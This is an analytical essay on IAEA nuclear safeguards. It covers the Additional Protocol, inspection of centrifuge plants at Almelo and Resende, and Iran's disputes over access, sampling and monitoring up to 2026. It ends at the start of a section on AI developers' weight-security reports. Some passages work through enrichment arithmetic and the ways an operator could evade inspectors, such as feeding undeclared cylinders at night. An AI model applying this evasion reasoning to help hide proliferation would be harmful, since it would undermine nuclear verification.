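The IAEA can learn little about a country from a single visit, so it combines its findings in a state-level evaluation. Analysts compare the state's declarations with inspection results, environmental samples, trade reports, scientific papers, satellite images and information from other governments, and look for inconsistencies.

Suppose one state's quarterly report lists an export of special pumps for enrichment plants to a state that has declared no enrichment work. The IAEA can ask the buyer to confirm the import, and the buyer must do so within 60 days. IAEA analysts may then find a journal article on uranium gas by engineers at the institute that received the pumps, and ask the buyer to explain. If the buyer replies that the institute uses the pumps for something else, inspectors can visit and take samples. The exporter's report, the article and the samples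 are all separate from the buyer's declaration, so a false declaration would have to be consistent with all three to go undetected.

When the IAEA began these evaluations in the 1990s, the staff responsible for inspections in a state wrote the assessment. A committee of division directors then reviewed it and recommended any follow-up to the head of the safeguards department. The approach later influenced routine inspections too. The IAEA (2014) told its Board that it wanted to focus on technical objectives instead of "mechanistically carrying out safeguards activities". States had made almost the same complaint in the Protocol negotiations.

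For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA normally concludes that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has an additional protocol in force, the agency may reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must have found no indication that the state diverted declared material or that there was undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country.

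"No indication" is weaker than proof of absence. During the negotiations, Germany objected that nobody could determine the absence of something. The secretariat answered that it did not claim to determine absence across a whole state, though it should be possible at a specific location. The broader conclusion covers the whole state, but it rests on an organised search that found nothing, so its reliability depends on the quality of that search. The IAEA renews the conclusion each year and can withhold it if new doubts arise.

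### The record so far

States that have adopted the Protocol mostly seem satisfied with it. For *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States*, Rockwood (2018) surveyed Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, and 20 of these states, whose nuclear industries ranged from large to almost nonexistent. They reported extra work, especially at the start. They had to change laws, find money and staff, and train plant operators and research institutes that had never dealt with safeguards.

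Nearly all respondents also reported fewer IAEA inspections and other visits afterwards. This fits the agency's practice of relaxing routine checks once it has found no sign of undeclared work. Respondents also mentioned better control of exports and closer cooperation between their own ministries, and on balance they thought the benefits outweighed the burden.

Rockwood's survey is good evidence that states can tolerate the Protocol, but it did not test whether inspectors would find a hidden plant. All the respondents had chosen to join, and a state that was hiding something would be unlikely to disclose it in a questionnaire. Baker's observation that the strengthened system has had no known major failure has a similar weakness, because a failure becomes known only if somebody discovers the plant.

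By the end of 2024, 137 non-nuclear-armed states (73%) had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the agreement, and four had neither.

Some of the states without an additional protocol in force have significant nuclear industries. In 2009 Rosenthal and colleagues counted six non-nuclear-weapon members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons that had more than one nuclear facility but no protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

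No state has to adopt the Protocol, so a government planning secret work can stay out. As a result, inspectors have the weakest rights in some of the places where they might need them most. Staying out has some drawbacks for the state, because the IAEA will not give it the broader conclusion and other states may wonder why it refuses.

A protocol in force normally lasts as long as the safeguards agreement it supplements. A state may also apply a protocol provisionally before ratifying it, but can then abandon it more easily, as Iran did in February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Kerr and Nikitin note that if a state with a protocol in force refuses a visit, the IAEA's director general can call for a special inspection. The IAEA used this power in 1993 but did not gain access to North Korea's two waste sites.

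## Centrifuge plants: inspection without revealing the design

The Additional Protocol's rules on managed access let a state keep trade secrets from inspectors. More than ten years earlier, operators of uranium enrichment plants had negotiated something similar to protect the design of their gas centrifuges. An owner would lose some sales if a competitor copied the design, but the greater danger was that a government could use it to make material for bombs.

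### The same machines for fuel and bombs

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall of the rotor. A small tube called a scoop draws off gas slightly richer in uranium-235. Because the gain is so small, operators link many centrifuges into a cascade, with pipes carrying the enriched gas from one machine to the next. Larger pipes, called headers, bring gas to the cascades and collect it afterwards.

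Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, modelled a plant in which each step multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.2. Natural uranium contains 0.71% uranium-235, so the ratio after n steps is

ratio = 0.00715 × 1.2^n

Eleven steps enrich uranium to about 5%, enough for reactor fuel. About 39 steps enrich it to 90%, a typical level for bombs. The centrifuges can be identical at every step. An operator can get the extra steps by connecting cascades in series or by running the product through the same cascade again. In the model, a cascade designed to make 5% uranium from natural uranium makes 34% uranium when fed 5% uranium, and 94% when fed 34%.

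Enriching uranium to 5% takes most of the work needed to make it weapons-grade. To make one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium, a plant needs about 5,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) if it starts from natural uranium, but only 1,200 if it starts from 5%. Goldston and colleagues estimated that a plant big enough to fuel 30 reactors could re-pipe an eighth of its centrifuges and make 17 significant quantities in a month if it had ten days' output in stock. They offer such figures only as a rough guide.

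Whether a centrifuge plant makes fuel or bomb material depends mainly on how the uranium gas travels through it, while the design secrets are mostly in the rotors, bearings and scoops. Those secrets have leaked before. Squassoni and Fite note in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted in 2004 to supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

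### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

At Almelo in the Netherlands, an operator refused to let IAEA inspectors into the cascade hall. Perricos recalled in PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants* that inspectors could work outside the hall but could not give any assurance from there that the plant stayed within its declared enrichment level.

*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) describes how disagreements over issues such as access delayed a common approach to inspecting centrifuge plants for more than a decade. Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany worked one out with the IAEA and Euratom in the early 1980s. Even the three European countries, which were partners in enrichment, found it hard to agree. By late 1981, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would settle terms for the Almelo plant without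 them.

The American contribution started from the violations that inspectors would have to detect. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) divided each violation into steps, such as bringing in uranium, altering the cascades and storing the product. They marked the steps an inspector inside the hall might detect, then matched those steps with instruments and ways of using them. They narrowed the resulting 290 combinations to ten example strategies with different degrees of access.

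Among other strategies, Gordon and colleagues considered having plant staff carry a sealed radiation detector through the hall while the inspector waited outside. The inspector would need proof of where the detector had been, and Gordon and colleagues doubted that this was feasible. They also warned that they had not yet established whether any of the strategies would work.

### Limited-frequency unannounced access

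The project's answer was to let inspectors into the hall a few times a year, on dates the state could not predict. This is limited-frequency unannounced access, and it applies to plants with a declared enrichment level of 5% or less. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, put the usual frequency at 4 to 14 visits a year. The IAEA typically asks to enter within two hours of notifying the authorities. Inside, inspectors may:

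- look for undeclared equipment that feeds uranium into the cascades or withdraws it;
- compare the pipes with reference photographs, to see whether anyone has connected cascades in series;
- measure radiation from the header pipes, which shows whether the gas inside is highly enriched;
- wipe surfaces for particles of highly enriched uranium.

The radiation measurements matter because an operator can run uranium through the same cascade twice without changing the pipes. The IAEA's criteria also mention sampling the gas itself, but operators seldom allow it. The reference photographs reveal sensitive details, so they normally stay at the plant in a container that both the IAEA and the state have sealed. Durst and colleagues state that inspectors do not need to verify the inside of the centrifuges.

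Inspectors spend most of their time outside the centrifuge hall, weighing and measuring cylinders of uranium during monthly or short-notice inspections and the annual stocktaking.

Random timing partly makes up for the small number of visits to the hall. Suppose an operator needs illicit piping in place for w days, and inspectors make v visits a year on randomly chosen days. The chance that at least one visit falls in that period is

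1 − (1 − w/365)^v

| Days the piping is in place | 4 visits a year | 14 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 32% |
| 30 | 29% | 70% |
| 90 | 68% | 98% |

If the 14 visits came at regular intervals, the operator would have about 26 days between them and could finish a ten-day job with no risk of an inspector arriving during it. Random dates raise that risk to 32%, which might deter a cautious government but still leaves a 68% chance of finishing undetected. These figures hold only if inspectors notice the piping whenever they enter and can come on any day. Durst and colleagues say that some countries do not admit them at night, at weekends or on holidays.

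Two hours gives an operator time to cover sensitive parts, but probably not to remove both new pipes between cascades and every trace of enriched uranium. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* acknowledges weaknesses in the Hexapartite model and warns that some plants could produce a significant quantity faster than experts used to assume.

### The panels at Resende

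In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges its navy had designed. Brazil had run a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s and renounced it in 1990. It had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no additional protocol.

Inspectors who visited that spring found parts of the site and its equipment hidden. Brazilian officials admitted this and said they did not have to disclose every detail of the process, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. In April, Brazilian officials limited inspectors to the area around the plant and to monitoring the uranium entering and leaving it, the Arms Control Association reported later that year. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) counted ten other centrifuge plants that the IAEA was already inspecting.

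Brazil said it was protecting a commercial advantage. Squassoni and Fite describe the Brazilian centrifuge as having two magnetic bearings instead of one. According to MercoPress' *Nuclear plant inspectors in Brazil* (2004), the science minister, Eduardo Campos, claimed that an electromagnetic device made the machines 30% more efficient. Some critics replied that Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, had tried such a design and dropped it as inefficient. Brazil reportedly also worried that two hours was too short a time to shield the machines before a visit.

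The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that the IAEA wanted to see more of the centrifuges to make sure nobody was diverting uranium to a weapons programme. On 19 October three inspectors entered the plant on Brazil's terms, which let them see the centrifuges' pipes and valves but kept other components hidden behind panels. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reported that part of their task was to find out whether these restrictions would impede their work.

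The two sides apparently reached a compromise by the end of the year. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the plant's first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The IAEA would add seals or surveillance at the points where gas entered and left the cascades. In November 2004, MercoPress reported in *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* that the plant would start by enriching small amounts of uranium with the agency's approval. Brazil formally inaugurated the plant in May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

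### Were the pipes enough?

Three days after the October visit, Palmer and Milhollin (2004) argued in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* that any screen would make the inspectors' job harder, if not impossible. Brazil could connect the centrifuges to a hidden supply of uranium and stockpile the product, while inspectors believed the plant was simply inefficient. Brazil had no obligation to produce a particular amount, so low output would not look suspicious. Palmer and Milhollin also feared that Iran would demand the same treatment.

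Suppose a plant reports a capacity of 100,000 separative work units a year, but its centrifuges can do 30% more. On Goldston and colleagues' figures, it could use the spare capacity to turn about 60 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium into nearly 5 tonnes of 5% enriched uranium a year. That is about three significant quantities of low-enriched uranium, which another plant could enrich further. Critics of the Hexapartite system had already complained that the IAEA did not check how much each centrifuge could enrich.

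Brazil argued that inspectors could see everything that entered and left the plant. It could also cite a smaller navy plant where the IAEA had accepted shielded centrifuges for years. Palmer and Milhollin answered that normal measurement uncertainty could hide far more material at Resende, because the plant was much bigger. IAEA officials were reportedly confident that the arrangements at Resende were adequate.

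Brazil's argument would be weak if inspectors had to stay outside the hall, for the reason Perricos gave about Almelo, but the compromise gave them more access than that. Undeclared uranium has to reach the centrifuges through a pipe, so inspectors who can follow every pipe to the casing can look for a hidden supply without seeing the parts inside. The panels would be a serious problem only if they also covered places where someone could attach a pipe. Public accounts of the deal are not detailed enough to show whether they did.

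Some of the suspicion was about where the centrifuges came from. Palmer and Milhollin thought that Brazil was probably hiding foreign designs. They pointed to a former employee of a German centrifuge developer, wanted in Germany for selling blueprints to Iraq, and cited evidence that he had helped Brazil too. Diplomats told MercoPress that the IAEA was less worried about a Brazilian bomb than curious about how Brazil had acquired the technology. Campos insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. Inspectors would have needed to see the machines to investigate this, but they could check whether a centrifuge was making bomb material without knowing where it came from.

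### Starting from the violation

Gordon and colleagues' approach suggests a general way to decide what inspectors should see. The two sides name the violation that inspectors must rule out and list the observations that would reveal it. Inspectors get access to those observations, and the operator can hide the rest.

| Violation | What would reveal it | What inspectors need | What can stay hidden |
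|---|---|---|---|
| Making highly enriched uranium | New links between cascades; highly enriched gas or particles | A view of the pipes, radiation measurements at the headers, wipes | Inside of the centrifuges |
| Making extra low-enriched uranium from undeclared material | Undeclared feed or withdrawal points; unrecorded cylinders | A view of every pipe up to the casings, and of the feed and withdrawal stations | Inside of the centrifuges |
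| Diverting declared uranium | Missing or underweight cylinders | Records, scales and measurements outside the hall | Most of the hall |

The IAEA now gives similar advice to designers of new plants. Designers should separate what inspectors do and observe in the hall from what the operator needs to conceal, and plan a walking route that lets inspectors see the pipes without seeing anything secret. They should use covers only as a last resort, where keeping inspectors out of a particular spot would not protect the secret.

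This approach fails if none of the permitted observations would reveal the violation. Gordon and colleagues found that access to the hall would not help inspectors detect the enrichment step itself when a plant makes extra low-enriched uranium, because centrifuges behave the same whether the 5% uranium they make is declared or not. An operator could connect undeclared cylinders at the ordinary feed stations at night and remove them before morning. The pipes would still match the photographs, and the detector and the wipes would show nothing above 5%, so more daytime visits to the hall would not expose the violation.

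Inspectors would need constant monitoring of the feed and withdrawal stations, which is why the extra measures there were an important part of the Resende deal. Goldston and colleagues discuss instruments that continuously weigh the cylinders at these stations and measure enrichment in the headers. However, the scales would not be fully under the IAEA's control, and an operator could get around the system by announcing that part of the plant was closed for maintenance. Inspectors could visit to check each closure, but that would be a heavy burden.

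Even unlimited access to Resende could not have shown that Brazil had no second enrichment plant elsewhere. To look for one, the IAEA would have needed information from outside the plant, such as where Brazil made its centrifuge rotors. An additional protocol would have required Brazil to declare this.

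## Iran: delayed access, self-collected samples and lost monitoring

Brazil and the IAEA argued over how much inspectors could see inside a declared plant. Iran's disputes with the agency, which have lasted more than twenty years, have also been about when inspectors may enter, who takes the samples and who keeps the recordings.

### The workshop in Tehran

In August 2002 the press reported that Iran was building a large underground nuclear plant at Natanz. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, asked Iran about it the next month. Iran agreed that he would visit in October but did not receive him until February 2003. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the first of three reports it issued under that title that year, Iran then declared two centrifuge plants at Natanz. Iran planned to install more than 50,000 centrifuges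 in the larger one.

Building the plants in secret was not necessarily a violation, because Iran, like Iraq before it, had to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But if Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium, it should have declared both the uranium and the test site. Iranian officials said they had never run such tests and had developed the machines from published information and computer simulations. The IAEA's centrifuge experts concluded that nobody could have reached the level of development they saw at Natanz that way.

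Public reports pointed to a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there but denied using uranium. If that was true, the workshop was not a nuclear facility and Iran did not have to declare it. The IAEA asked to visit and take samples, citing Iran's stated policy of transparency. Iran replied that it did not have to allow this without an additional protocol in force. The legal argument was reasonable if Iran was telling the truth about the workshop, but inspectors could not check that without the access Iran was refusing.

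Iran gave way in stages.

| 2003 | What the IAEA asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | A visit and samples | Iran refused |
| March | A visit | Iran opened part of the workshop but said it had no keys to one building |
| May | A full visit and samples | Inspectors saw the whole workshop but took no samples |
| July | Samples | Iran refused |
| August | Samples | Inspectors took them, and noticed considerable alterations since March |

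Iranian officials said the alterations were meant to turn the workshop from a store into a laboratory. The IAEA warned that the changes might make the samples less accurate. Even so, laboratories found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared inventory. The agency gave Iran the results on 16 September.

In 1991 Iran imported about 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas without reporting it. When inspectors examined the cylinders in March 2003, one was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran said that 1.9 kg had escaped through leaking valves, and later added that the storage area could reach 55°C in summer. In October it admitted using the missing gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye between 1999 and 2002. It said the tests had enriched uranium to 1.2%, far too low for a bomb. The IAEA concluded that Iran had used the story about the valves to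 conceal the tests, and that it should have declared the test facility.

Iran dismantled the test equipment at the end of 2002, before the IAEA first asked to see the workshop. In early October 2003, officials told inspectors that they had scrapped the centrifuges. At the end of the month, they showed inspectors the centrifuges, which had been stored elsewhere in Tehran.

The highly enriched particles were harder to interpret. Iran said they had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, which contradicted its earlier claim that the programme was home-grown. In 2005 the IAEA found that the evidence tended to support a foreign origin for most of the particles. The samples had therefore exposed a false account, but they did not show that Iran had made highly enriched uranium itself.

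### What a delay can erase

At Kalaye, about six months passed between the first request and the samples. A state can use that much time to remove equipment, replace walls and floors, destroy papers and agree on a story.

Iran removed more of the evidence at Lashkar Ab'ad, a site near the town of Hashtgerd. Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, writes that the agency first mentioned the site to Iran in May 2003. That same month, Iran dismantled a pilot plant there for enriching uranium with lasers. Inspectors could not enter until August, after the equipment was gone, and could not take samples until October.

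Goldschmidt blames such delays partly on the Additional Protocol, arguing that its notice periods do not set a deadline for the state to let inspectors in. He proposed that the UN Security Council require any state that the IAEA had reported to it for breaking a safeguards agreement to give inspectors access to places, files and staff within 24 hours.

Uranium particles are harder to remove. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, wrote for the Arms Control Association in 2015 that laboratories can detect billionths of a gram of nuclear material, and that no state could be confident of erasing every trace from a place where it had used such material.

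Rauf's claim applies better to a renovated building than to a demolished one. The IAEA (2022) described four undeclared locations in Iran. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at three of them, but Iran had cleaned and levelled the ground at the fourth so thoroughly that the agency saw no value in visiting. Sampling for uranium also reveals little about weapons work that does not involve uranium.

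A state can't remove evidence held elsewhere by altering one site. The alterations at Kalaye did not replace the 1.9 kg of gas missing from a cylinder in another laboratory, and they could not change foreign suppliers' records or satellite images already taken.

### Parchin: samples taken by the inspected state

Parchin is a large military complex near Tehran. Other governments gave the IAEA information, including satellite pictures, indicating that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The cylinder appeared to be a chamber that could contain the blast from up to 70 kg of high explosive. Weapons designers can use such a chamber to study how explosives compress the core of a bomb, with another dense metal in place of uranium.

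Iran had let inspectors into Parchin twice in 2005. Goldschmidt writes that Iran allowed them to choose one of four areas, where they picked five buildings. The IAEA called this a "visit" and did not invoke the Additional Protocol, which would have required inspectors to wait for sample results before looking around. The agency did not yet know about the chamber.

In February 2012 the IAEA asked to see the building, and Iran refused for more than three years. Satellite pictures from that period showed workers covering the building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls and part of its roof, and letting large amounts of liquid run out of it. Workers also demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

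Access became possible in July 2015, when Iran and six world powers concluded a deal that limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran agreed separately with the IAEA to answer old questions about weapons work, and the two sides made a confidential arrangement for Parchin. Associated Press' *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin* reproduced a draft, which two officials said matched the final version. It set out the following steps:

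- Iran would send photographs and videos of places that both sides had agreed on, with allowance for military secrets.
- Iran would supply seven samples from inside the building, and others from two points outside the complex.
- Iranian staff would use their own equipment, built to the IAEA's specifications, and put the samples in the IAEA's containers under its seals.
- The head of the IAEA would then visit the site as a guest of the government.

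In September Iranian staff took the samples by wiping surfaces with cloths, which IAEA staff do themselves in a normal inspection. Rauf describes the usual kit as six sterile cloths, which go back into a bag after use. Inspectors collect several such bags at each place and seal them on site. The IAEA's laboratory near Vienna then replaces the labels with anonymous numbers, analyses one set and sends others to laboratories abroad. The laboratories have to agree before the agency reports a result.

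Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said that the agency had been in charge of the process and could vouch for the samples. According to The Times of Israel's *Iran: UN nuclear watchdog did not oversee Parchin sampling*, the controls listed by his deputy for safeguards, Tero Varjoranta, included video and still cameras, satellite positioning to confirm the location, IAEA-approved sampling points, and a check that staff followed each step. Varjoranta added that the IAEA had let inspected states take their own samples more than 40 times before.

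Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, gave a different account, saying that no inspector had entered the site to take samples or to supervise. The two accounts can both be true if the IAEA directed the work from a distance, as Olli Heinonen, another former head of safeguards, described it in the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*. He noted that outsiders had not learned whether inspectors watched live video or received recordings afterwards. Live video would have allowed inspectors to tell the person taking the samples to wipe a different spot.

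Heinonen also objected to Varjoranta's count of precedents. He knew of no other case in which the IAEA had let a country take its own samples while investigating it for possible weapons work. Rauf had defended the use of Iranian technicians shortly before, but he had assumed that inspectors would watch directly from inside the room and hand over their own kits, so his defence doesn't cover what happened at Parchin.

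Iran had plausible reasons for insisting on collecting the samples itself. CBS News' *IAEA chief defends controversial Iran inspection technique* cites Iran's fear of espionage at military sites. Rauf mentions another risk, that inspectors might carry in uranium particles on their clothes from a plant in another country. The IAEA had made a similar mistake in Iraq.

The controls protected well against crude fraud, such as wiping a wall in a different building or swapping the bags on the way to Vienna, but less well against poor sampling. A technician who wiped lightly, or avoided the dusty corner behind a pipe, would produce an authentic sample with little on it, and the poor technique might be hard to see on video.

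Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The IAEA (2015) reported in December that its samples contained none of the explosive compounds or ingredients that would have indicated such long-term storage. Amano and Varjoranta had seen no chamber during their visit, only an empty, recently refurbished building with an incomplete ventilation system. New satellite images supported the earlier evidence of a large cylinder at the site in 2000. The agency concluded that its information did not support Iran's account.

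The sample result was weaker evidence against Iran than it sounds, because washing and refurbishment that could remove traces of an explosives test could also remove traces of stored chemicals. The IAEA wrote that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify anything there.

The samples also contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The agency mentioned them in a footnote and said two were too few to indicate a connection with nuclear material. In FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), Heinonen wrote that an inconclusive result normally leads to a request for new samples, and that the IAEA had not reported making one. FDD, a Washington think tank, opposed the nuclear deal, but his point about procedure does not depend on that. The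 Board of Governors had closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work on 15 December 2015, less than two weeks after receiving the report.

### The recordings Iran kept

The 2015 deal gave inspectors access to things that ordinary safeguards do not cover. The IAEA monitored Iran's production of centrifuge rotors and bellows (the flexible sections that join rotor tubes), as well as its heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Iran also began applying the Additional Protocol again, as it had from 2003 to 2006.

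In February 2021 Iran stopped doing both. Parliament had ordered this after almost three years of renewed American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A temporary arrangement kept the IAEA's cameras running, but Iran held the recordings and the IAEA could not watch them. Iran said it would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions and would otherwise erase them.

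Inspectors who receive a complete recording late can still use it to count the rotors a workshop made months earlier. But they get no early warning, and they depend on the state to preserve the recording. Seals and digital signatures can reveal that someone has altered a recording, but they can't recover one that the state has erased or refuses to release.

In June 2022, the month the Board criticised Iran over the uranium particles at undeclared sites, Iran had all the cameras and other equipment for monitoring the deal removed. After that, there was no new monitoring data to hand over. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost, and would not be able to restore, continuity of knowledge of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate.

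A simple balance shows why a later visit cannot replace the recordings:

rotors missing = rotors at the start + rotors made − rotors broken − rotors found

Suppose inspectors knew of 2,000 rotors when the cameras stopped. Three years later they find 4,000, plus the remains of 500 broken ones. If Iran made 2,500 in the meantime, none are missing. If it made 3,500, then 1,000 are somewhere else. Inspectors can't learn how many the workshops made by recounting the 4,000. They also can't date a rotor from its material, as they could date North Korea's plutonium from its americium.

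Inspectors could still examine purchases of raw material and the workshops' own production records. Old operating records helped a great deal in South Africa. But Iran would have to supply most of the records, and inspectors would have no independent count to check them against.

A thousand missing centrifuges could make about one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, if each did five separative work units a year. Starting with uranium already enriched to 60%, they could make the same amount in about a week, by a rough calculation that leaves out setup time.

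Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. In a reply that the IAEA circulated in 2025, Iran said that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons does not prohibit this and that inspectors were monitoring the whole stock. Both statements were correct at the time. Without the cameras, inspectors were unsure how many centrifuges Iran had, but they were still verifying its declared uranium.

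### The lost stock

This ended on 13 June 2025, when Israel began 12 days of air strikes on Iran. The United States later joined the strikes, which destroyed one of the three enrichment plants then operating and at least badly damaged the other two.

The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on the eve of the strikes, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. In Goldston and colleagues' model, only about ten more enrichment steps would take it to 90%.

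The stock is also small enough to move in a few trucks. As solid uranium hexafluoride it would take up about 130 litres, less than a bathtub holds, though Iran would have to divide it among many containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction.

On the day the strikes began, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded plant. By the end of June, the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. In early July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

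Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported that Iran took no steps to carry out the agreement and declared it void. Inspectors had nonetheless visited some of the 13 facilities unaffected by the strikes by November 2025, and all 13 at least once by February 2026, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Iran did not let them into any of the seven damaged facilities.

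On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The IAEA carried out no inspections in Iran during one later reporting period, as the European Union complained in a statement. From 12 to 15 September the IAEA inspected the Bushehr nuclear power station, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%.

Inspectors may be able to recover part of the uranium account, unlike the count of rotors, because they know what was there before the strikes and can measure whatever Iran shows them. But suppose Iran presented 400 kg and said that the other 40.9 kg lay under the rubble of a bombed plant. The missing uranium would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moist air once its container breaks, so the remains could be scattered through tonnes of contaminated debris.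 At Tokai, the IAEA and a cooperative operator took years to settle how much plutonium had gone into waste from a working plant. At a bombed site, inspectors might never determine whether Iran had lost the missing uranium or hidden it.

Iran may also have an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It told the IAEA about a new plant at Isfahan shortly before the June 2025 strikes, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

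### Iran's reasons for keeping inspectors out

Iran says it remains committed to safeguards but cannot apply them normally while under attack. On 2 February 2026, less than four weeks before the second round of attacks, it told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it cited the American president's repeated public threats against its nuclear sites. According to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iranian state television's Press TV, Najafi argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect.

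Iran also fears that inspectors' findings could help an attacker. If inspectors located the surviving uranium, anyone who obtained their report would know where to bomb. Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. The fear is plausible, because the United States had kept intelligence it gathered through UNSCOM in Iraq, and the Associated Press saw the IAEA's confidential November report on the day member states received it.

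The distrust extends to individual inspectors. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state can object to any inspector the agency proposes, or withdraw its acceptance later. Goldschmidt writes that in January 2007 Iran turned down ten proposed inspectors and objected to 38 it had previously accepted. The IAEA replied that this would make its work less flexible and less efficient. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several more. Grossi said they made up about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. Iran linked that decision to Western pressure at the Board, which suggests retaliation as well as distrust.

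A right to object to inspectors makes sense because a state that suspects one of spying can hardly be expected to prove it. But a state can also use this right to remove the inspectors who know its plants best. Goldschmidt suggested that a state in breach of its agreement should have to give reasons for its objections, and that the head of the IAEA should decide whether to accept them.

The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but maintains that Iran's duties still apply. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The month before, the IAEA's Board had referred Iran to the Council for non-compliance, for the first time in 20 years. The referral was largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto sanctions.

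The military threat gives Iran a strong reason not to reveal where it keeps the uranium, but a weaker reason not to report how much survived, which it could do without naming a location. It is harder to judge whether the threat justifies keeping inspectors out of the bombed plants. The plants' locations are already known, but inspectors would learn how much damage the bombs had done, which the attackers would like to know. However, as long as Iran reveals nothing, other governments have to allow for the possibility that the whole stock survived, and some may see that as grounds for another strike.

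In its report of 13 November, the IAEA proposed a gradual return of inspectors. It also said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This is not a finding that Iran had done so. The agency had last verified the stock 17 months earlier, though its goal is to verify it every month.

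The Board met the following week. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Grossi told members the only inspections in the last quarter had been at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. They added that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from entering the damaged plants. This did not answer Iran's objection, which was the threat of further attacks. On 29 November, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026), the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes.

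## What AI developers report about weight security, and what outside reviews found

Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to report its uranium, but no treaty requires AI developers to report how they protect their model weights. Outsiders depend mostly on the companies' own publications, some of which also meet legal requirements. One of the most detailed is the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published in February. In August it published a second report that corrected the first.

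### What Anthropic declared

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Its more capable models get ASL-3, which should protect their weights from most would-be thieves, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and companies that spy on competitors. Anthropic left three kinds of attacker out of scope:

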